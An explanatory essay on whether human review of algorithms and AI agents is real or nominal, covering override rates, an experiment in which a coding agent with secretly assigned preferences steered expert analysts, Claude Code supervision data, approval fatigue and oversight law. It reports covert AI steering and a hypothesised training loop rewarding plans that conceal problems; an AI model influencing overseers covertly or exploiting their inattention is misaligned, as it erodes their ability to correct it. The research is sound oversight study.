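An organisation can easily work out how often its staff overrule a system if it records which recommendations they accept and reject. Staff in Polish job centres overruled about 1% of one tool's recommendations, while doctors often dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them. Neither rate is enough to judge whether oversight works, because that also depends on which disagreements were right. Overrides are also harder to count with AI agents, which often suggest an option before the person has formed an opinion, so the person has no need to overrule anything.

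### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three "assistance profiles". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the scoring system in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* A clerk filled in a 24-item questionnaire, and each answer added between 0 and 8 points. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile, and more than 59 put them in the third. Women received one point automatically. Someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4, and someone who thought the job centre should find them work received 7.

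People in the second profile could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in the third could not use any of the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them seldom ran. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

The Polish government originally intended the tool to be advisory, and clerks could refuse the profile it calculated. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

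In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. These were the views of job centres, not individual clerks, but they suggest that the clerks' 1% override rate is weak evidence of confidence in the tool.

The clerks changed 1% of profiles, so they could have corrected the tool's mistakes for at most 1% of people. If the tool put 10% of people in the wrong profile, they corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes. They could have corrected them all only if the tool was wrong no more than 1% of the time, which is hard to believe of such a crude questionnaire.

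However, clerks could also influence the result before the computer calculated it. They had to match what people told them to prewritten answers, such as one of 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and choosing a different answer could change someone's profile without overruling anything. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. Some people had reason to want the third profile, which came with free health insurance and no duty to look for work. Clerks may therefore have influenced more than 1% of results, though nobody recorded how many.

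Offices also varied around the national average. In many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others its result was only one part of a broader assessment.

The government decided to abolish the scoring system by December 2019 after outside scrutiny, not because clerks had overruled it. Panoptykon, a digital rights organisation, had used freedom of information law to obtain the scoring rules. The state audit office had found that the system could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis. Unemployed people had no right to challenge their profiles or ask for human intervention.

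### Police, courts, employers and hospitals

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Prisons in Catalonia use another, RisCanvi, to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff can change the ratings in both, but outside auditors and journalists have found that they seldom do. When staff accept a wrong rating, a woman may go without police protection because her risk was rated too low, or a prisoner who could safely leave may stay in prison because the rating was too high.

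Staff elsewhere overrule recommendations much more often. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline, who had information that the score left out, rejected about a third of the "mandatory screen-in" labels.

American judges also depart from risk scores, and not always because they doubt the prediction. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia found that judges responded to the scores but systematically deviated from them, notably by being lenient to young defendants. Young people tend to score as high risk because they reoffend more often, but a judge can believe the score and still think youth is a reason for a shorter sentence. Anyone who counts that override as an error is assuming that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence.

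Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges improved on an algorithm's bail recommendations when they overruled them. Most judges did worse than the algorithm. A small minority did better, and there was some evidence that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. An override rate for the whole court would mix the two groups, and two judges with the same rate could deserve very different amounts of discretion.

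Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar problem in hiring. Employers introduced a test that rated job applicants, but managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Recruits hired by the managers who did this most tended to leave sooner, which suggests that those managers were not acting on something the test had missed. How long someone stays is only one measure of a good hire, but it is an important one in jobs with high turnover.

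Doctors overrule software far more often than the Polish clerks did. Prescribing software warns them about allergies, high doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and they often dismiss most of the warnings. But dismissing a warning takes less effort than changing a profile. The doctor has already chosen a drug when the warning appears, so dismissing it usually means carrying on as planned. A clerk who overruled a profile had to reject a result that was already on the screen and perhaps justify this to a supervisor. Some of the gap between the two rates must come from this difference in effort, and some from software that warns doctors about things they already know.

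### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate doesn't show whether doctors are overriding the right alerts. Suppose prescribing software issues 1,000 alerts, of which 50 point to a real danger, and doctors override 900. The override rate is 90% whether they followed all 50 real warnings and overrode only false alarms, or overrode all 50 real warnings along with 850 false alarms.

A moderate override rate is no more informative. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes/no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers overrule exactly 100. If 90 of those overrides are correct, 20 of the final decisions are wrong. If only 10 are correct, 180 are wrong, nearly twice as many as without any review.

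To tell these cases apart, an organisation needs to know how often the system is wrong and which recommendations its reviewers rejected, so it has to check a sample of accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones. It also needs a way to establish the right answer, which can be difficult. A court can see whether a defendant it released committed another crime, but not what a defendant it kept in jail would have done. For the Polish profiles, there was no agreed standard, because deciding who deserved help was partly a political question.

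Reviewers who often overrule recommendations are willing to disagree, but they may be bad at choosing when. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. The radiologists often overruled its confident predictions, and on average they did not perform better with access to it. Many of those overrides probably made the diagnosis worse, even though a hospital could have cited them as proof of independent judgment.

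Changes in the override rate over time can also mislead. If reviewers disagree with a system less each month, its recommendations may be improving, or, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the reviewers may be growing more acquiescent. They suggest looking at other behaviour too. If people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or take no longer over complicated cases than simple ones, they may have stopped paying attention. An efficient expert might also get faster, so these signs justify investigation but don't prove bad oversight.

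### An agent with a hidden preference

Override rates are especially hard to interpret when there is no right answer, because following the recommendation isn't a mistake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, studied this situation in a randomised trial published in October 2026. An analyst may have an AI agent write the code and run the numbers but expect to keep control of the important choices. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the trial as a test of whether experts make those choices themselves or defer to their agents.

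Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts data about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advice service for farms, and its board had to decide whether to offer the service to every farm or close it. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that the board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and submitted a recommendation and an estimate of the service's effect.

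Before reaching a recommendation, analysts had to make four choices about method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs.
- They could compare the productivity of farms with and without the service, adjusting for other differences, or use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time.
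- They could assess the effect for the cooperative's whole membership or only for the farms enrolled in the service.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

For each of the four choices and the final recommendation, both options were defensible. The researchers picked at random which one the agent would favour and gave it hidden instructions to argue for that side. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent also had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts could reject anything the agent proposed, but they did not know that it had an assigned preference.

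On the four choices about method, they sided with the agent 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because its side was random. The table shows, in percentage points, the four effects the researchers set out to measure.

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose on the four questions of method | +72 | below 0.001 |
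| Which policy they recommended | +17 | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The 72 percentage points and the 86% describe the same result. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the difference is 72 points.

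The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. Each of the 50 analysts made only one recommendation, and a trial this small could easily have missed a real effect of 17 points, so the result doesn't show that analysts guarded this decision more carefully. The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, by steering the choices that produced the estimate. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This result is exploratory and the sample is small, but indirect influence is plausible, because an analyst who has let the agent pick the measure, the method and the farms may have little left to decide once the estimate falls above or below the board's target.

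KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. This is better evidence of deference than the 86%, because an analyst without an opinion has no strong reason to reject a reasonable suggestion. But on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst took a position, so there were probably few cases in which it had to change an analyst's mind. The analysts who switched may also have been responding sensibly to good arguments. However, the agent would have argued for either option, and KIberblick reports that it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

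When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. No one suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

Analysts asked why they used difference-in-differences will naturally give a statistical reason, whoever first suggested the method. A manager therefore can't use such explanations to tell how much independent thought went into a decision, and asking analysts whether the conclusion was their own wouldn't help much either. This doesn't mean that the analysts were lying or had forgotten what happened; they recalled most of their decisions accurately.

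The analysts did not make mistakes by following the agent, since both options were defensible. According to 凤凰网, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median analyst finished in 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. An employer might reasonably accept some loss of independence in return for such large improvements.

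Deference would cause harm when many analysts use agents with the same preferences. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams might then reach the same conclusion and treat their agreement as strong confirmation, although it came partly from a shared tool. A reviewer checking any one report would find no errors. The problem would show only when someone compared many reports, as with the bias that builds up through individually correct overrides.

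The trial has limits besides its size. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, so ordinary agents may be less persuasive. The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Analysts working in a field they know well might resist more, though 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

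### How users supervise agents

Anthropic's usage data give a better idea of how people supervise agents in everyday work. By default, Claude Code users must approve every action, but they can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

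Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from checking each action in advance (a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms) to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong (a "switch").

Interruptions are therefore some evidence that experienced users haven't stopped supervising. But an agent that doesn't need permission can do more in a single turn, so interrupting 9% of turns may still leave a larger share of its actions unchecked. The experienced users are also people who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions, so some of the difference between them and newer users may come from who stays rather than from what people learn.

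People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than overruling it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. This figure doesn't measure how many turns needed correcting.

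Supervision was less common for complicated work. In agents that Anthropic's business customers and other developers had built on its models, 87% of actions for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks. Approving each step is harder when a task has hundreds of them, but those are also the tasks in which a person is least likely to foresee what the agent will do. Claude Code partly made up for this on complex tasks by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more often than users interrupted it, though this helps only if it asks when it needs to.

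In these customers' systems, 73% of the actions appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures need some caution because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see any human review outside the data it received. "Some human involvement" also covers much more than a careful check. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and people have since started using agents for much more.

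Later figures from Anthropic's offices suggest that reviewing everything is becoming impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a human. The easiest way for an employee to speed up the work is then to approve more and read less. Anthropic adopted agents unusually early and builds them itself, so most workplaces probably don't face this problem yet.

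In another account of Claude Code, Anthropic describes people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. That may be fine for a website, where the owner can see whether it works. In the farming trial, deciding how included choosing what to measure and which farms to count, and those choices may have largely settled what the cooperative should do.

### Why agents are harder to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make effective oversight harder. Someone reviewing a risk score assesses one number, while someone supervising an agent has to follow its plan, tool use, messages to other agents and outputs, often at a pace faster than they can read. The supervisor also usually wants the agent to finish a job for them, so they benefit from approving its work quickly.

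Repeated requests for permission cause what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving actions but stop paying attention to them. An agent that asks before every trivial action can therefore get less real supervision than one that asks rarely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents the shortcuts that developers use to cope with the demands of overseeing software agents. Developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work, so people are likely to keep using them until one fails badly.

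People may also stop an agent too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, might not work for agents that act quickly in unfamiliar situations or take irreversible actions. By contrast, Polish clerks who wanted to change a person's profile met that person before the decision took effect.

Mitchell and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, and is therefore less prepared to take control when something goes wrong. A programmer who only approves an agent's code may gradually lose the ability to spot its mistakes, and someone who learns the job this way may never develop that ability.

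It is plausible that people get worse at supervising AI agents over time, but the evidence is still limited. Some of it comes from people's own accounts of losing concentration, and some from studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Neither shows how much worse someone gets after a year of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while it works. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which suggests that some people do adapt, though it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

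Tired reviewers could also make the agents worse. Developers often treat approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train later versions on them. If people approve confident, easily skimmed plans without checking them, training could favour those plans over ones that disclose problems. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. If it did, people would overrule the agent less and less often, and its developers could easily mistake that for progress.

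## What makes the power to overrule substantive rather than nominal?

The power to overrule is substantive when reviewers can change the outcome (causal power), know enough to see when they should (epistemic access), can stay focused (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out these conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They consider reducing risk the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a reviewer needs all four to do that reliably.

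The conditions come from philosophy, law and psychology rather than from an experiment, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how fully each condition must be met. The conditions are mainly useful for working out what to fix. For example, training won't help reviewers if their managers reverse every override, and reviewers who can't tell which recommendations are wrong won't benefit from a bigger override button.

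Sterz and colleagues also argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result, so anything that excuses a reviewer, such as having no time to find an error, also makes the oversight ineffective.

### Power over the outcome

Reviewers have no causal power if the stop button is broken or if everyone ignores their decisions. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". A reviewer may also spot an error but be too late to stop it if the system allows only a fraction of a second to object. How much power a reviewer needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need to stop it immediately, but an admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard a ranking of applicants and report the problem to the supplier.

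The university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant had little power to overrule it. They read conversations that students had already finished, so they couldn't correct an answer before a student saw it. In the interface that Faas and colleagues redesigned, a filter for choosing which conversations to review made the task more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases gave tutors a sense of community. But Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for it when a reviewer's corrections don't change how the system behaves. The study had only eight tutors, but this conclusion is hard to dispute, because their feedback changed the assistant only once.

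### Knowing which recommendations are wrong

Reviewers need at least a rough idea of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would happen if they stepped in. Experienced child-welfare staff could catch bad scores because they had heard the call, whereas people forecasting test scores had only the facts the model had already used.

Time matters as much as information. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that one reason oversight often fails is that reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) reproduced this problem in workshops where psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

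Many participants tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline marks. Some picked the answers that were easiest and most enjoyable to mark. That might keep a reviewer motivated, but there is no reason to expect the AI's mistakes to be in those answers.

Explanations can make people accept more recommendations, whether or not the recommendations are right. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with this result, and later work on when explanations help. Chen and colleagues found that showing how much each feature had counted didn't help, but showing examples did, because people could reason from them. In experiments by Kim and colleagues with language models, people got better at telling right answers from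 wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. The law students who outperformed their AI system on most requirements also had links to the case file. Explanations seem to help when they give the reviewer something to check, and not when they only make the recommendation sound reasonable.

Research by Bahner and colleagues, cited by Sterz and colleagues, suggests that people who encounter a system's mistakes in training also become better at noticing them later. Reviewers who have only seen a system succeed may not know what its failures look like. But Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies, so an employer should test whether its own course works.

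Another approach restricts what people can choose. In a method Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a shortlist that contains the right answer with at least some fixed probability. If the shortlist has only one option, the system decides. Otherwise, a person picks from the list. On some tasks, people and the system together were more accurate when people had to stay within the shortlist. Limiting how far people could adjust the test-score model also led to better decisions. However, people restricted to the shortlist can't choose the right answer when it is missing, which could happen up to one time in 20 if the guarantee is 95%.

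### Paying attention

A reviewer can have power and knowledge but be too tired or bored to use them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a lack of self-control, although it is caused by the job rather than a weakness of character. Reliable systems make the problem worse, because it is sensible to attend to something else when a system is nearly always right, and each month without an accident makes checking feel less necessary.

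People also tend to avoid mental effort. Louise David and colleagues found this tendency across a wide range of tasks and people when they analyzed more than 100 studies, according to *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think* in Communications of the ACM. An employer who expects reviewers to concentrate hard on every case all day is therefore expecting something unusual.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether the design of a system could make people think harder. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and replace it with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

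Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The three designs had similar effects, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
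| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Thought the system was complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Making people think first reduced the share who followed a wrong choice from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did far better on the same meals. People got 51% of these meals wrong without the AI and 92% wrong when they saw its suggestion immediately, so the suggestion seems to explain a little under half of those mistakes.

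Thinking first also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals, because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes but rejected more of its good advice. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that people who had to think first found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. Requiring people to think first could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong recommendation is much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

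Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People found the designs that made them think first more complex, but the differences in trust and in how much they liked the system could easily be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that people who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, and it may just mean that people who trust a system follow it.

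Even so, it is a problem for anyone who chooses an interface by asking users what they think, because high trust could mean either that a system is good or that nobody is checking it. In this experiment, a satisfaction survey would have given no reason to choose the designs that helped people catch mistakes, and might have counted against them.

Another concern was that the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. Only those people clearly benefited on the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. But the two groups made similar gains in finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy thinking hard and from 9% to 26% for the rest.

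Forming a judgment before seeing the system's recommendation may not help elsewhere, especially as it did not help overall in the heart-sound trial. It may also be impossible in some jobs. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment and then compare it with the system's from people whose judgment depends on what the system shows them. A radiologist can look at a mammogram before seeing the marks an AI has added, but a surgeon who sees the patient's organs through computer-generated images has no separate view to start from.

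### Wanting to overrule

Some reviewers have the wrong aims. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrules high rankings for people of colour. More often, the reviewer has two jobs that can conflict. A human resources manager might have to invite the strongest candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. If correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking alone.

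Penalties for overruling can also make the power nominal. Polish job-centre clerks feared trouble if someone questioned their decisions, and doctors have reason to fear a lawsuit. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may lead reviewers to accept a bad recommendation when they doubt they could justify rejecting it. But having to justify a decision can also make people more careful, so it isn't clear that organisations should drop the requirement. They could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the system, so that reviewers couldn't avoid the report by agreeing.

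Lumbroso proposes that each recorded decision include what would have changed it. A hotline worker might write that she closed a case because the violent partner had moved out, and that she would have investigated if he still lived there. A colleague could check whether he had moved out and whether she decides similar cases the same way. The evidence for this proposal is thin, since most of Lumbroso's examples come from his own software projects. People can also make up reasons afterwards, as the analysts who repeated their AI agent's arguments may have done. But a colleague could still check a made-up reason of this kind and find it wrong, which isn't possible with "I reviewed the file and agree."

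Dull or pointless work can also weaken a reviewer's good intentions. It can make reviewers passive, but Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in badly designed jobs may also overrule a system just to feel needed. In the marking workshops, participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve considerations for designers. They did not test whether an interface built this way helps people catch more errors.

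Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that most discussion of oversight focuses too much on one person and one machine. Professionals learn much of what they know from each other, so a reviewer's ability to catch errors depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected. A confident score might stop someone from asking a colleague for a second opinion, and chatbots may be worse because they tend to agree with their users. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed people's judgments 49% more often than other people did.

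The argument is theoretical, but it helps explain why staff in Allegheny County often corrected for faulty scores without realising that the tool itself was faulty. Each odd score would have looked like an isolated mistake to the person who saw it. Regular meetings to compare odd scores, or a direct line to the developers, might have revealed the pattern.

### Green's objection

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they have two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight that the policies require. And because policymakers assume that they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. When critics say that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, an agency can answer that a human makes the final decision. This seems to meet the objection, even though nobody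 has fixed the tool, and it gives the agency and its supplier someone else to blame when the tool goes wrong.

Green doesn't think better training or interfaces are enough. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Afterwards, it would have to track how often staff overrule the algorithm.

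Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to give up on human oversight before working out what it requires. They point out that people sometimes catch a system's errors, as in Allegheny County, and that researchers are learning what helps them do so. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that oversight never works, but a weaker one to Green, whose proposal would allow human oversight wherever an agency had shown that it worked. The four conditions fit quite well with Green's proposal, since they suggest what to test and the proposal makes someone responsible for testing it.

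The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad algorithms is harder to establish. A survey of policies can't show that agencies would have rejected a tool without the promise of a human reviewer. But the experiments on perceived fairness and legitimacy give the claim some support, because a brief mention of a human often made people more accepting of an automated decision.

Those experiments also suggest a problem with Green's own solution. When an official usually just followed the algorithm, people rated the procedure about as fair as when a human decided alone, so the public might vote to approve oversight that is only nominal. Public review would work better if the agency had to publish how many errors its reviewers caught in a realistic test.

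Another objection is that Green's standard is stricter than the one governments apply to officials working without algorithms, who also make mistakes. If an agency can't afford the tests, it may keep a worse system. The best version of the proposal would therefore compare the combined performance of the algorithm and its human reviewers with what the agency does now. A test before launch might also overstate how well the reviewers will perform, since a year of correct recommendations could make them complacent.

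### What the law requires

Some laws require little more than formal authority. According to the European Corporate Governance Institute, Washington State's law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review", which essentially means that someone has the authority to change the decision. The institute also notes that most rules call for assessing the algorithm's predictions in isolation, even when a human must make the decision. A regulator could therefore approve an accurate algorithm even if its human reviewers make the final decisions worse.

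Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision-making under the GDPR* explains that organisations can make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, where a contract makes it necessary, or where the law authorises it. Lawyers read "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement, as Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes, so adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22.

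*Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the leading case, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that produced scores but did not grant or refuse loans. The banks that used the scores could say that an employee made the final decision. If neither SCHUFA nor the banks had made an automated decision, an applicant could be refused because of a score and have no protection under Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

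This question is close to asking whether the recommendation in effect decides. According to Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a bank employee's involvement must rest on real reflection and not just be for show. Matheson thinks the Court's ruling should apply only to circumstances like SCHUFA's. In practice, a court also couldn't tell from a bank's override rate what staff do when a score is wrong.

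In a simpler case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026, the largest recent penalty, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* that the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings automatically. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. It told DutchNews.nl (2026) that it would challenge the fine and that its current policies include human review.

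If the Dutch regulator is right, nobody had to decide how much human involvement is enough. That question is harder when a company's reviewers approve nearly everything. The regulator addressed it in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft required reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when the case calls for it.

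Britain has since moved away from the EU's approach, replacing its version of Article 22 with new provisions on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Companies can now automate more decisions, but a decision still counts as automated only if it lacks meaningful human involvement. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, that involvement must be active and genuine, come early enough to influence the decision before it takes effect, and be backed by authority to change it. Many employers don't seem to meet this standard.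 A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective oversight.

California has the most explicit definition, which Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes. It has three parts: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, must review and analyse that output and any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, decisions with this kind of human involvement fall outside the rules on automated decisions.

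The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by making oversight a duty in its own right. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Sterz and colleagues, this means reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to ensure reviewers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

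These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

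| Law | What the human must be able to do, or do | Effect of meeting the test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The limits on automated decisions don't apply |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Take an active part before the decision takes effect, with authority to change it | The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply |
| California | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
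| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, interpret, disregard, reverse and stop the system, while aware of automation bias | The system meets one of several duties for high-risk systems |

Unlike the AI Act, the other three laws let an organisation escape obligations by adding a human, which gives it a reason to do the minimum. Baum and Laux also contrast the common reading of Article 22, which requires someone to approve each decision (a gate), with the AI Act, which they think requires someone who can step in (a switch). A loan officer may have to do both, approving each loan while watching for signs that the scoring system has gone wrong. Someone absorbed in individual loans could easily miss the wider problem, as the physicians did in the heart-sound trial.

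All four tests cover power over the outcome, and the AI Act and California's rules also cover knowledge explicitly. They cover attention and intentions less fully. Sterz and colleagues note that the AI Act mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases, and that it has almost no requirement equivalent to fitting intentions. The Act also requires reviewers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input, which matters a great deal when a reviewer is checking a score based on missing data. More importantly, none of the tests sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

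### An audit of human review

An organisation can measure this itself by planting errors. For example, it could take 400 past cases where the right decision is known, or where a panel of experts agreed on one without seeing the system's recommendation. It would change 40 of the recommendations to wrong ones, leave the other 360 correct, and mix the cases into reviewers' normal work.

The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, because reviewers may catch an absurd recommendation and miss a plausible one. Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which cases contain the errors. It would be wrong to plant errors in live cases that could affect someone. Closed cases avoid this problem, as long as nobody acts on the result.

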